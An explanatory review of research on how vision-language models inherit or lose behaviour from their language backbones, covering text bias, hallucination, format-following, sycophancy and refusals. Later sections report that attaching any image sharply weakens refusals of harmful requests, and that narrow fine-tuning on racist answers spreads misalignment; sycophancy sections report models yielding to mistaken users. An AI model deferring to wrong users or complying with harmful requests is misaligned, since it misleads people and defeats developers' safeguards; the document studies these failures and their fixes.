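In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when the text contains false claims, unlike in the cases above. They took 5,500 questions about photographs, documents, maths problems and web pages, and tested each with three different texts in turn. One was a true description that was enough to answer the question correctly without the image, one was a false description that would lead to a wrong answer, and one was an unrelated passage from Wikipedia. GPT-4o wrote the true and false descriptions for most of the questions. The prompt warned the models that the text might contain errors.

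For each question, Deng and colleagues also recorded the model's answer from the image alone and its answer from the text alone. If the two differed, they checked which one the model gave when it had both the image and the text. The preference for text is the share of text answers among those that matched either one. The table shows results for some of their ten models on ordinary photographs with false descriptions.

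| Model | Accuracy without the description | Accuracy with a false description | Preference for text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9% | 68.2% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 70.8% | 27.1% |
| Claude Haiku | 50.1% | 25.5% | 82.7% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 85.5% | 50.8% | 29.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 79.5% | 28.7% | 85.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 83.0% | 42.9% | 67.6% |

With one false sentence added, LLaVA-NeXT 7B lost nearly two thirds of its correct answers, while Claude Sonnet lost none. Qwen2-VL 7B lost 35 percentage points even though the preference measure showed that it usually followed the image. This is presumably because many of its answers matched neither the image nor the text, and the measure excludes those answers.

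The consequences are clearest when models identify a website's brand from a screenshot and the page's code. A phishing site can put another company's name in the code to avoid detection. When Deng and colleagues tested this, Molmo 7B's accuracy fell from 87.4% to 41.4%, while Claude Sonnet's stayed at 90.2%.

The pattern of errors fits the formula. Models tended to follow the text when they were confident in their text-only answer and unsure of their answer from the image, and to follow the image in the opposite case. Text related to the question had more influence than unrelated text. In Phi-3.5, placing the text before the image strengthened the preference for text, which the formula doesn't predict. Deng and colleagues suggest this effect comes from the language model, since language models are already sensitive to input order.

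However, trusting a description is different from expecting women on a beach to play volleyball. The text beside an image in the training data usually describes it correctly, so a model that relies on such text will often predict well. The model could learn to rely on it during image training, even if its backbone had no strong expectations. Relying on text also helped in the same experiment, where true descriptions raised LLaVA-NeXT 7B's accuracy from 79.5% to 92.3%.

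Deng and colleagues favour unequal training scale as the explanation. Suppose training uses $N$ text examples and $M$ examples with images. Under certain assumptions, they derive upper bounds on the model's expected loss, which contain the terms

$$\frac{M}{N+M}\,\varepsilon \;\text{ for text}, \qquad \frac{N}{N+M}\,\varepsilon \;\text{ for images with text}$$

where $\varepsilon$ measures the conflict between learning from the two kinds of data. With 99 text examples for every example with an image, the terms are $0.01\varepsilon$ and $0.99\varepsilon$. This makes it plausible that a model will do worse on images. But a high upper bound doesn't mean that the loss itself is high, and a model with a high loss on images needn't make errors that follow the text.

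The same researchers also fine-tuned LLaVA-NeXT 7B on 1,000 examples, which included true, false and irrelevant descriptions as well as questions with no description. Its accuracy rose from 28.7% to 71.3% with false descriptions and fell from 92.3% to 87.6% with true ones. A thousand examples could hardly offset the imbalance with text pretraining, and they probably didn't teach the model to see. By the Codex test, it was already capable of using the image before fine-tuning, and the warning in the prompt gave it reason to. Telling models to focus on the image had much less effect than fine-tuning. In Qwen2-VL 7B, the average preference for text was 14.2% with that instruction and 16.8% with an instruction to focus on the text.

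### Image features that resemble text too closely

In *When Language Overwrites Vision*, Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) look for the cause in the vectors that represent an image inside the backbone. A backbone compares vectors to determine which parts of its input are relevant to each other, so image vectors need to be somewhat similar to text vectors. Saini and colleagues argue that training makes them too similar, and that the image vectors pick up strong components reflecting general statistics of language, which obscure finer visual detail.

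To measure this, they collected token vectors from image captions and computed the principal components, which are the directions along which the vectors vary most. If $v$ is an image vector, $m$ is the average caption vector and $k_1, k_2, \dots$ are these directions, then the part of the image vector that lies along them is

$$z = \sum_i \big((v-m)\cdot k_i\big)\,k_i$$

Their score for modality alignment is the length of $z$ divided by the length of $v-m$. For example, in two dimensions, if $v-m$ is $(3, 4)$ and the only text direction is the first axis, then $z$ is $(3, 0)$ and the score is 3/5, or 0.6. The score was high in the early and middle layers of the backbone. The strongest directions were nearly the same across several collections of captions.

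To correct this, they subtract the part of each image vector that lies along the few strongest text directions. This requires no training and, in the two-dimensional example, leaves $(0, 4)$. The table compares two models before and after the subtraction.

| Measure | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | LLaVA-1.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| POPE score | 87.3 → 88.4 | 82.8 → 83.8 |
| Captions that mention an absent object | 35.2% → 29.8% | 52.8% → 45.6% |
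| Objects in the image that the captions mention | 67.1% → 67.5% | 77.9% → 75.1% |

Saini and colleagues tested the model's expectations about particular objects with images that contained a dining table but no person, cup or bottle. The ordinary model often mentioned such missing objects, and the remedy cut these errors by more than half on average. On most measures it also did slightly better than contrastive decoding, which compares the model's predictions for clear and distorted images.

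The improvements are modest, since about 85% of the faulty captions remained. The removed directions also may not contain the expectations that cause hallucination. When Saini and colleagues translated the vectors of single image patches into their nearest words, the unaltered vectors often gave punctuation or words such as "a" and "in". After the subtraction, the same patches gave "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck". Directions shared by all captions that resemble punctuation seem unlikely to encode the fact that cups often stand on tables. They could still make visual details harder for the backbone to use, which would weaken the evidence against the linguistic prior without changing the prior itself.

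Saini and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize 80 kinds of object. It did better on the altered vectors at every layer of the backbone, which fits this reading. Subtracting directions can't add information, so the details must have been there already and become easier to extract. Removing equally strong directions unrelated to text would show whether it matters that these come from language.

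This account is nearly the opposite of Sun and colleagues' view that hallucination results from poor modality alignment. Both could be true if image vectors resemble text too much in general but match it poorly in the details. In that case, a training method that only pushes image and text vectors closer together might make hallucination worse.

### Useful expectations and larger models

Removing the linguistic prior altogether would be a mistake, as Fang and colleagues also argue, because the same expectations carry much of a language model's knowledge. Without those expectations, Frozen couldn't have named the Wright brothers from a picture of an aeroplane. *How Vision-Language Tasks Benefit from Large Pre-trained Models* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes systems that use the prior on purpose. A language model supplies likely wording, and CLIP scores how well it matches the image.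 This is close to multiplying a prior by visual evidence, and it lets a system work without training on captioned images.

A strong prior also protects against errors of perception. Suppose a model sees a third leg in 2% of pictures of two-legged chickens, and one pictured chicken in 100,000 has three legs. Then nearly every third leg the model sees is a mistake, and it will be right more often if it ignores them. Vo and colleagues' test pictures of animals are unusual because every one shows an extra leg. But someone who asks how many legs a pictured chicken has may well ask because the picture looks odd, so the frequency of three-legged chickens in ordinary photographs is a poor guide to what this user's picture shows.

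It's less clear whether larger models handle the conflict better. Fang and colleagues report that larger models more often override a misleading expectation, and that the bias is becoming hard to observe in strong models when the conflict is simple. Similarly, Deng and colleagues found that the preference for false text fell from 85.5% in the smallest LLaVA-NeXT model to 67.6% in the largest. Vo and colleagues found the reverse. Qwen2.5-VL gave the expected wrong answer 52.6% of the time with 7 billion parameters and 67.9% with 72 billion, and the larger of two Pixtral models was also more biased. In Fang and colleagues' own regressions, the prior had a slightly stronger effect on the larger model in both families where they tested two sizes.

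The formula could reconcile these findings. A larger model may have a stronger prior because it has memorized more, but it may also get better evidence from an image. The better evidence could matter more when the image is clear, as in a photograph of women playing soccer, but the stronger prior could outweigh it when the evidence is one thin extra leg and the prior is a fact as familiar as the number of legs on a chicken. Researchers could test this by gradually making the extra leg more conspicuous and comparing the point at which models of different sizes start to count it.

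## Instruction following, bias and refusals after images are added

A backbone brings its expectations about words into a vision-language model. If its developers have already trained it as an assistant, it usually also brings the ability to follow a requested format, stick to a correct answer when the user doubts it, and refuse harmful requests.

Researchers can measure how the training between the original backbone and the finished vision-language model changes this behaviour by giving both models the same text without an image. They can measure the effect of adding an image by giving the finished model the same request with and without one.

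### Instructions about the form of an answer

In *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models*, Shiono, Miyawaki and colleagues (2025) built versions of LLaVA-1.5 on two backbones, Llama 2-Chat 7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They gave the backbones and the finished models the same text tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. Each prompt specified the word to output for each answer. Sometimes the words were natural, sometimes arbitrary ("foo" for a positive review), and sometimes swapped, so that the model had to write "negative" for a positive review.

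The score penalizes extra words:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Precision, $P$, is the share of the output's words that belong to the correct label, and recall, $R$, is the share of the label's words that appear in the output. If the correct label is "positive" and the model writes "The movie review is positive", the scorer ignores "the", so $P$ is 1/4, $R$ is 1 and the score is 0.4.

Training on LLaVA's usual image data lowered the scores considerably. For one positive review, Llama 2-Chat output the single word "positive", as the prompt required. After the image training, it wrote a full sentence saying the review's sentiment was positive.

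To separate the effect of the images from the effect of the examples, Shiono and colleagues made four sets of 5,000 training examples from the same photographs. Two sets contained the photographs and two contained only captions, and one set in each pair specified the format of the answer. Models trained with format instructions scored higher whether or not the examples contained photographs, and training on captions alone also lowered the scores when no format was specified. Fine-tuning on examples that never ask for a format is therefore enough to produce the loss, even without images.

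Adding the 5,000 format examples to LLaVA's data, where they made up about 3% of the total, recovered much of the loss. The score on a test of image understanding fell from 50.4 to 49.4 with Llama 2-Chat and rose from 45.4 to 49.0 with Llama 3.1. By the Codex test, the loss looks like misalignment, since a small change in training brings out an ability the backbone already had.

Shiono and colleagues think the tuned models mostly gave the right answer in the wrong form. This explanation is less convincing for Llama 2-Chat, whose recall after LLaVA training was only 49.9%, about what random choice between the two labels would give. A model that ignores an instruction to swap the labels would also have low recall, so part of the loss may come from failing to follow that instruction. They report recall only for the vision-language models, so it is unclear how much of this problem the backbone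 already had.

### Wider language ability

Most developers of early vision-language models didn't check whether their models had become worse at text. Srivastava, Harun and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Multimodal Large Language Models Using Continual Learning*, tested this on nine language models with 160 million to 7 billion parameters, all trained with the LLaVA-1.5 recipe. Five got worse at language tasks overall and four got better. The gains came from tests of understanding and common sense, skills that questions about pictures may also exercise. The losses were much larger on Lambada, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and smaller models typically lost more.

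They also cite a much larger loss in PaLM-E, a Google model for robots, which did 87% worse than its backbone on a range of text-generation tasks. LLaVA lost less. According to figures cited in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2024), the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna scored 6.57 on a benchmark of conversations graded by GPT-4. The LLaVA model built on it scored 5.92, below even the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna.

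Mixing text into the training data seems to prevent most of the loss of language ability. *Exploring Multi-Grained Concept Annotations for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) reports that its model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, dropped significantly after pretraining with images but returned to about the backbone's level after instruction tuning. It also describes two earlier projects that kept their models' language ability by making about two thirds of the training data text-only. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) found that a much smaller share, 17%, reduced the loss in a Basque model and improved its answers about images. The largest Qwen3-VL model, trained partly on plain text, also kept its language ability. The loss is therefore better described as a fault of particular training recipes than as a consequence of adding images.

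### Sycophancy about pictures

Sycophancy is common in text models and also occurs in vision-language models. In *Have the Vision-Language Models Lost Confidence?*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2024) tested for it on ten kinds of visual task and found that models agreed with users even when the image contradicted them. How much they did this varied with the task, the user's tone and the model's size.

*Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel* (Pi, Miao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether images make models more likely to change an answer after a user offers an opinion. Models answered yes-or-no questions about an image, and then the same questions about a written description that contained the answer. For example, the description might mention a boy in a blue shirt when the question was whether his shirt was blue. The user then offered an opinion, right or wrong, usually adding that they weren't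 sure. The table shows how often the models changed their answers.

| Model | With the image | With the description |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 8B | 19.4% | 13.5% |
| InternVL2 76B | 13.1% | 0.1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 8B | 15.6% | 5.0% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 8.7% | 2.1% |
| GPT-4o | 12.4% | 7.5% |

All five models changed their answers more often with images than with descriptions. But a description states the answer outright, while an image only shows it, so the description is stronger evidence. A model could therefore change its answer more often with images even if it gave the user's opinion the same weight in both cases. Suppose it treats the user's remark as evidence that favours "no" by 5 to 1. If the image favours "yes" by 4 to 1, the combined odds are 5 to 4 for "no", and the model changes its answer. If the description favours "yes" by 1,000 to 1, the combined odds are still 200 to 1 for "yes",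 and the model keeps its answer.

The results mostly fit this explanation. InternVL2 76B scored lower with images (683) than with descriptions (795) even before the user gave any opinion. When Pi and colleagues lowered the resolution of the images, models changed their answers more often. GPT-4o is harder to explain this way, because it changed its answers more often with images even though its initial scores were close (677 and 690). InternVL2 8B also broke the pattern by doing worse with the description than with the image when the user simply rejected a correct answer and asked again.

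Pi and colleagues suggest that models are less confident about images because of unequal training scale. The resolution test can't show this, and adding noise wouldn't either, because a blurred or noisy image is weaker evidence for any model.

These results don't establish that the sycophancy came from the backbone. Pi and colleagues compared two inputs to LLaVA-NeXT after its image training, so the description condition doesn't show how the backbone treated text before that training. A proper test would also give the descriptions and the user's opinions to the backbone. If the backbone deferred to the user as often as LLaVA-NeXT did on descriptions, inheritance would be the natural explanation.

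Measuring sycophancy only in the final answer may also miss part of the behaviour. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) points out that earlier work on vision-language models did this, although a model may read something correctly from the image and then abandon it while reasoning.

Researchers use the word "sycophancy" loosely. *To See or To Please* (Hong and Quan, 2026) defines "visual sycophancy" as answering a question about an image that has been blanked out, even though the model's internal signals register that the image is missing. This happened in 28.1% of 9,000 cases across nine models. Since there is no mistaken user to agree with, this behavior is closer to guessing than to flattery. The Qwen3-VL models declined to answer in 93% to 98% of cases, while Pixtral 12B gave an answer in 72%. All of these models read images with the help of a language model, so such a large difference probably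 has more to do with how developers trained them than with their basic design.

### Stereotypes

There is even less evidence on social stereotypes. *Assessment of Multimodal Large Language Models in Alignment with Human Values* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes discrimination and sycophancy among the 46 tasks in its benchmark of 1,002 questions. Every question includes at least one image, so the benchmark can't be run on a text-only backbone.

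A matched test would need descriptions that carry the same social cues as the photographs, such as a person's apparent age, sex and ethnicity. This is difficult because writing "a young Black man" draws more attention to those traits than a photograph does. If a model gives stereotyped answers more often to photographs than to descriptions, the cause could be the backbone, captions in the image data, or the wording of the descriptions. None of the studies described here separates these possibilities, so it is still unclear whether stereotypes pass from the backbone unchanged.

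### Refusals of harmful text

Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, compared how often three backbones and the vision-language models built on them refused the same text prompts, given without an image. They counted a response as compliance if it contained no phrase from a list of standard refusals. One test consists of harmful instructions. Another, XSTest, contains 200 unsafe questions and 250 safe ones that sound unsafe, such as how to "shoot" a photo.

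| Backbone → vision-language model | Complied with harmful instructions | Answered unsafe questions | Answered safe questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B → LLaVA-1.5 7B | 3.3% → 6.5% | 9.5% → 26.5% | 74.0% → 91.2% |
| Vicuna 13B → LLaVA-1.5 13B | 0.4% → 2.1% | 5.5% → 10.0% | 75.2% → 85.2% |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B → MiniGPT-v2 | 0.0% → 19.0% | 3.0% → 16.5% | 68.4% → 88.8% |

The last column shows that the models became more willing to answer in general, which is an improvement when the question is about photography. One would expect this from training examples in which the assistant nearly always answers. Next-token prediction on such examples makes answering more probable, and nothing in them shows which questions to refuse.

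A classifier flagged 247 of LLaVA's training examples as unsafe. Retraining without them lowered the rate of answers to unsafe questions from 26.5% to 22.5% for the smaller LLaVA and from 10.0% to 6.5% for the larger one. Zong and colleagues conclude that cleaning the data only partly restores safety. This is clearly true for the smaller model. The larger one still differs from Vicuna on this test by only one percentage point, or two questions out of 200, although a gap also remained on the harmful instructions.

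In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) filtered the text and images before training Llama 2-Chat 7B on LLaVA's data, then had another model judge the responses. On two text-only safety tests, the share of harmful responses rose from 10.4% to 54.4%, so the model had lost much of its tendency to refuse. Its performance on general language tests stayed about the same.

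It also refused 19.6% of the harmless questions in XSTest, down from 68.0%. The 68.0% is puzzling because Zong and colleagues' results imply that the same Llama 2-Chat refused only about 32% of the safe questions. Different system prompts or lists of refusal phrases might explain the discrepancy, but it means that the size of such changes depends heavily on how researchers measure them.

Lee and colleagues also looked for the change inside the network by comparing the two models' internal activity on potentially harmful questions. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. It was close to 1 in the first layers and fell to about 0.2 in the deepest. In layers 6 to 14, which Shen Li and others had identified as important for recognizing and refusing harmful requests, it was about 0.5.

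These numbers alone are weak evidence, since the deepest layers changed more. The better evidence is that keeping layers 6 to 14 fixed during the image training preserved some of the refusals, while fixing the deeper layers that had changed most helped less. So the loss seems to depend on which layers change rather than on the total amount of change.

The Codex test does not suit refusals well, because someone who makes a harmful request wants the harmful answer. A model that complies is aligned with that user's intent in a narrow sense, but misaligned with what its developers and most other people want.

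### Refusals when there is an image

Lee and colleagues' model gave harmful responses in 96.2% of cases on three tests with images, compared with 54.4% on text-only tests. The two sets of tests contain different requests, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of adding an image.

Safeguards learned from text also carried over poorly to images. Keeping layers 6 to 14 fixed helped with text but only modestly with images. Lee and colleagues then tried preference training on another vision-language model, built on Tulu 2 7B. The table shows the share of harmful responses.

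| Preference data | Text-only tests | Tests with images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 95.4% |
| Text only | 40.9% | 90.8% |
| With images | 19.5% | 14.0% |

Training on text-only preference data cut harmful responses to text requests by more than a third but hardly changed the rate for image requests. The image data came from a different collection, so its advantage may not be due to the images alone. The text data's small effect on image requests doesn't depend on comparing the two datasets.

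Liu and colleagues ran a matched test with 1,110 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless picture that isn't needed to understand the request. They tested two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and ShareGPT4V, a similar model, and had a separate language model judge whether each response was safe.

| Input | LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-1.5 13B | ShareGPT4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.9% | 0.7% | 4.1% |
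| Request with a caption | 5.5% | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| Request with the picture | 61.5% | 31.8% | 57.1% |
| Request with the picture, after correction | 3.2% | 0.8% | 1.5% |

The first three rows come from the same weights, so forgetting during training can't explain the difference between them. Blank images had a similar effect, so the content of the pictures isn't the cause either. Liu and colleagues argue that any image moves the model's internal activity away from the region in which the backbone learned to refuse. Plots of this activity show separate clusters for inputs with and without images.

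Their correction reverses the shift. If $h$ is the internal activity at the last position of the prompt with the picture, $h_{\text{text}}$ is the activity for the request alone and $h_{\text{blank}}$ is the activity for the request with a meaningless image, the corrected activity is

$$h^* = h + \alpha\,(h_{\text{text}} - h_{\text{blank}})$$

For example, suppose the activity has only two components, with $h = (2, 3)$, $h_{\text{text}} = (1, 0)$ and $h_{\text{blank}} = (1, 3)$. With $\alpha = 1$, the corrected activity is $(2, 0)$. The correction removes the 3 that any image would add to the second component and keeps the increase from 1 to 2 in the first, which comes from this particular picture. The correction reduced the unsafe rate of LLaVA-1.5 7B from 61.53% to 3.15% without further training when it was applied in every layer and calculated separately for each request.

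The most natural reading is that the backbone retains the ability to refuse, but that this ability often isn't engaged when there is an image. The results with real pictures are more informative than those with blank images, where this result is almost guaranteed because $h$ and $h_{\text{blank}}$ are the same and the correction replaces them with the text-only activity.

They also suggest that the correction does more than restore the backbone's behaviour. On a second set of harmful prompts, LLaVA-1.5 7B gave unsafe responses to 12.7% of the prompts without images and 21.5% with them. The correction reduced the rate with images to 4.6%, well below the original text-only rate. The corrected model still did nearly as well on two general tests (77.3 instead of 79.2 on one, 66.1% instead of 68.0% on the other), so it can't have been refusing everything. But neither test was designed to catch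 refusals of harmless requests that sound harmful, where excessive caution would show up first.

Liu and colleagues use "backbone" to mean the finished vision-language model with text-only input, not the original Vicuna. Their experiment therefore does not measure the loss of refusals that image training had already removed. Zong and colleagues' comparison shows that LLaVA had lost some of these, so both image training and the presence of an image weakened its refusals.

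### Narrow harmful training with images

In the studies above, models lost refusals as a side effect of ordinary image training. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) studied the effect of training on harmful examples. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, which already accepts images, on 1,500 examples that paired photographs of faces with racist answers. They then asked the model about unrelated subjects to see whether it would show the emergent misalignment already found in text models.

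The researchers trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the network. For a matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, an adapter of rank $r$ has $r(m+n)$ adjustable numbers. A 2,000 by 2,000 matrix has four million entries, while its adapter has 32,000 numbers at rank 8 and 512,000 at rank 128. Another model scored the responses from 0 (harmless) to 100, and they kept the worst of three responses to each question.

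| Adapter rank | Text prompts | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2 | 39.1 |
| 128 | 41.2 | 70.7 |

Before fine-tuning, the model scored 1.4 on the questions about images. After fine-tuning, the score rose steadily with adapter rank but levelled off at the highest ranks, reaching 71.4 at rank 256. The trend doesn't show that rank itself matters, because a larger adapter may learn the harmful examples more thoroughly in the same number of steps.

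Gulati and Raval conclude that text-only tests can badly underestimate misalignment in a vision-language model. The result at rank 8 strongly supports this, since a text-only test would have found almost nothing. It is less clear that images generally bring out misalignment more readily than text does. Every harmful training example contained an image, so the image questions were closer to the training data. The image questions also used everyday photographs, many of which presumably show people, while the text prompts covered general knowledge and reasoning. In text models, too, misalignment can depend on a cue that resembles the harmful examples. Training on harmful text and then testing with images would show whether the gap reverses.

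They also examined the fine-tuned model's internal activity. If $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ measure how strongly the activity extends along each principal component, the share captured by the first $k$ components is

$$\rho(k) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

About ten components captured 60% to 70%. Gulati and Raval infer that the misalignment occupies a small part of the space of possible activity. But they computed these percentages from the fine-tuned model alone, and the original model's activity might be just as concentrated. Applying the formula to the difference between the two models would be more informative.

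To undo the damage, they subtracted the average difference between the two models' activity, which lowered the score from 70.7 to 50.4 at best, so a single direction accounts for some of the misalignment but far from all of it. Fine-tuning on about 2,000 harmless examples from an unrelated subject lowered the score to 40.8. The study's other weaknesses include its reliance on one small model. It also reports the same score, 39.12 ± 1.51, for rank 8 with all the harmful data and for a model trained on a mixture with only 10% harmful data. One of these may be a copying mistake, so the claim that 10% is enough to do serious damage needs checking.

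### Does the stage of training matter?

These results suggest that when developers add images, a model keeps its tendencies from pretraining but more easily loses those from post-training. That would be bad news, because most of the safeguards come from post-training. The table shows how far the evidence fits this pattern.

| Behaviour | Learned mainly in | After image training |
|---|---|---|
| Expecting common words and familiar facts | Pretraining | Kept, sometimes against the image |
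| Predicting the next word of ordinary prose | Pretraining | Weakened, especially in small models |
| Keeping to a requested format | Post-training | Weakened, mostly avoidable |
| Refusing harmful requests | Post-training | Weakened on text, much more so with images |
| Agreeing with a mistaken user | Both | Present, and more common with images than with descriptions |
| Social stereotypes | Pretraining | Not compared with the backbone |

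The losses on Lambada are the clearest exception. Lambada tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, which is what pretraining teaches, yet image training damaged this skill more than the other language skills that Srivastava and colleagues measured. They also cite earlier evidence that instruction-tuned models forget less than base models during further training, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that post-training adds only a fragile layer.

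Sycophancy doesn't help to decide the matter, because it has roots in both stages and its survival could count for either side.

In some of these cases, the model still had the abilities but used them less. Training on a few thousand examples restored much of the attention to format, and changing the model's internal activity brought back refusals. LIMA suggested that a thousand good examples can turn a base model into a passable assistant, so it isn't surprising that 150,000 examples of a slightly different assistant can change the model's behavior again.

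I think the content of the new training explains the pattern better than how early the model learned each behavior. Training on LLaVA's examples reinforces fluent English and common knowledge, so those persist. The examples contain few refusals and apparently no format instructions, so they do little to keep the model refusing or following formats. They also contain little narrative prose of the kind in Lambada, which would explain why Lambada is the exception. On this view, developers can preserve a safeguard by continuing to train it with both images and text, whichever stage it came from.

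Researchers could test the two explanations against each other using Minder and colleagues' models, which learned the same written values either throughout pretraining or only at its end. They would turn both kinds into vision-language models using identical image data unrelated to those values. If the values learned throughout pretraining survived better, even after controlling for how strongly each model held them before image training, the stage of training would matter in its own right.

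## Other causes of the same failures and tests that separate them

In one experiment from *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 counted correctly in only 15.1% of edited pictures. In 84.5% it gave the answer that would usually be right. An expectation overriding the image could explain this, but so could the vision encoder missing the edit, since the usual number is the best guess when nothing looks different.

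Wrong answers alone therefore can't show that a vision-language model inherited a fault from its backbone, though researchers sometimes assume this. *CounterCount* (2026), for example, attributes the transfer of language biases to the use of pretrained backbones, but cites other work for this rather than testing it. The table lists inheritance and four rival explanations.

| Proposed cause | What we should find if it is right |
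|---|---|
| The backbone's weights carry strong expectations | The image vectors contain the detail, and changing only the backbone changes the errors |
| The encoder misses the detail | Nothing can recover the detail from the encoder's output |
| The connector loses the detail | The detail is present before the connector and absent after it |
| Image and text representations don't match | The model fails on things that both parts can handle separately, unless image training connected them |
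| The image training data are biased | Errors follow common answers in those data, whatever the backbone |

Several causes can operate at once. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) lists two more, low image resolution and training that never requires a model to reverse its answer when the image changes.

### Looking for the detail inside the network

Vo and colleagues used simple classifiers, called probes, to detect extra legs from a network's internal activations. Other studies have used probes to look for a wider range of details.

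*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared open vision-language models with their own encoders on six visual tasks, such as estimating depth. The encoders' output was good enough for the tasks, but the full models often did little better than chance. Probes worked about equally well at every layer, which is evidence against the connector losing visual information. The models' multiple-choice answers also resembled those they gave without an image.

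When Fu and colleagues fine-tuned one part at a time, training the backbone helped more than training the encoder or connector. They conclude that the backbone is the bottleneck. But the backbone is also by far the largest part, and training it could help most even if the fault began elsewhere.

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated how often models answer incorrectly despite having registered the evidence. They asked LLaVA-1.6 7B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs. At each layer of the backbone, they converted the image vectors into rankings of words. If "yellow" ranked above most other colours in the part of the image showing a car, they took this as evidence that the model had registered a yellow car. One probe combined the rankings from all layers, and another checked whether the model had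 located the object.

The probes found the necessary evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Since probes make mistakes, Veikherman and colleagues also derived a lower bound. Let $\mu$ be the true share of errors in which the model had the evidence, and $m$ the share in which the probes found none. They then added noise to the object in each picture, which raised the second share to $m'$. If the probes come up empty at least this often when the evidence really is absent, then $m \geq (1-\mu)\,m'$, so

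$$\mu \geq 1 - \frac{m}{m'}$$

For LLaVA, $m$ is 15.6% and the bound is 77.5%, which implies that $m'$ was about 69%. The bound for Qwen is 61.0%.

Veikherman and colleagues then made the models give more weight to the part of the image containing the object. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probes had found evidence and 12% of the others. The difference suggests the probes measure something real, although the questions covered only simple attributes.

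Other studies point the same way:

- Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, tested ten models on pictures such as a blue banana. Models that gave the wrong answer had registered the visual evidence as strongly as models that gave the right one.
- *NoLan* (2026) reports that LLaVA's encoder, used alone, could detect whether objects were present in cases where the full model hallucinated.
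- *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) describes 83 cases in which Qwen3-VL hardly responded to a change in the image. Probes on the encoders of six models distinguished changed from unchanged images 72% to 79% of the time. However, a probe can detect that an image has changed without recovering the detail that matters for the answer.

A prompt can also test whether the encoder missed a detail, because no wording can restore information the encoder failed to capture. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) put example images and answers before the question. On images that contradict expectations, accuracy rose by 27.2% for Qwen3-VL 235B and 15.1% for the 32-billion-parameter version. Accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed, so the models weren't simply learning to give unusual answers. By the Codex test, the models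 were already capable of many of the right answers.

Together, these results make a missed detail an unlikely explanation for most errors about colour, material and the presence of common objects. The evidence is less clear for spatial questions. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) describes probes on 14 encoders and cautions that a failed probe doesn't prove that the encoder lacks the information. Those probes used an average over all the image's patches, which could remove a detail that individual patches contain.

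Even a successful probe doesn't show that the model inherited the failure from its backbone. The model might ignore a detail because of the backbone's expectations, because image training gave it little reason to use the detail, or because the detail arrived in a form the backbone couldn't use.

### When images and words don't match

*Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg et al., 2026) attributes many failures to poor alignment between image and text representations. It argues that scale won't solve the problem, because images and text contain different information. For example, two photographs of city streets may look almost the same while their captions mention different things. In one such pair, the image vectors had a similarity of 0.96 and the caption vectors 0.44, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way.

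Such differences limit what a linear connector, like the matrix in the original LLaVA, can do. Suppose four concepts have the image vectors 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the text vectors (1, 1), (2, 1), (3, 2) and (4, 2). In both sets, the step from the first concept to the second equals the step from the third to the fourth, so the same analogy holds in images and text. But no matrix can match all four pairs, because a matrix that turns 1 into (1, 1) must turn 4 into (4, 4) instead of (4, 2).

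A more flexible connector could match these four pairs, so the mathematics doesn't show that real models must fail. Gideoni and colleagues therefore also trained versions of LLaVA-1.5 7B with an encoder that had learned from labelled images but never from captions. They removed concepts such as pizza and umbrellas from the paired images and text. The encoder and the backbone each already handled these concepts separately. The researchers did the same with a much smaller model whose encoder and backbone stayed unchanged.

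| Model | Named the concept, full training data | Named the concept, concept removed |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 87.3% | 21.5% |
| Small captioning model | 84.0% | 1.2% |

When its image training included no pizza, LLaVA described a pizza as a large, round pie with a crust. So the model had plenty of visual information, and its backbone had learned the word from text, but it didn't connect the two. Fine-tuning on text without the word "pizza" could also have made LLaVA less likely to use it. That explanation is less convincing for the small model, because its backbone never changed.

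This shows that a failure can arise between two capable parts. This failure matters most for things that image training seldom covers, since including pizza in the training data largely solved the problem. Models can have a related difficulty recalling facts about things they can name. *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (Ashok, Chaubey et al., 2025) found that models recalled facts about half as well when they had to identify the subject from an image instead of its name.

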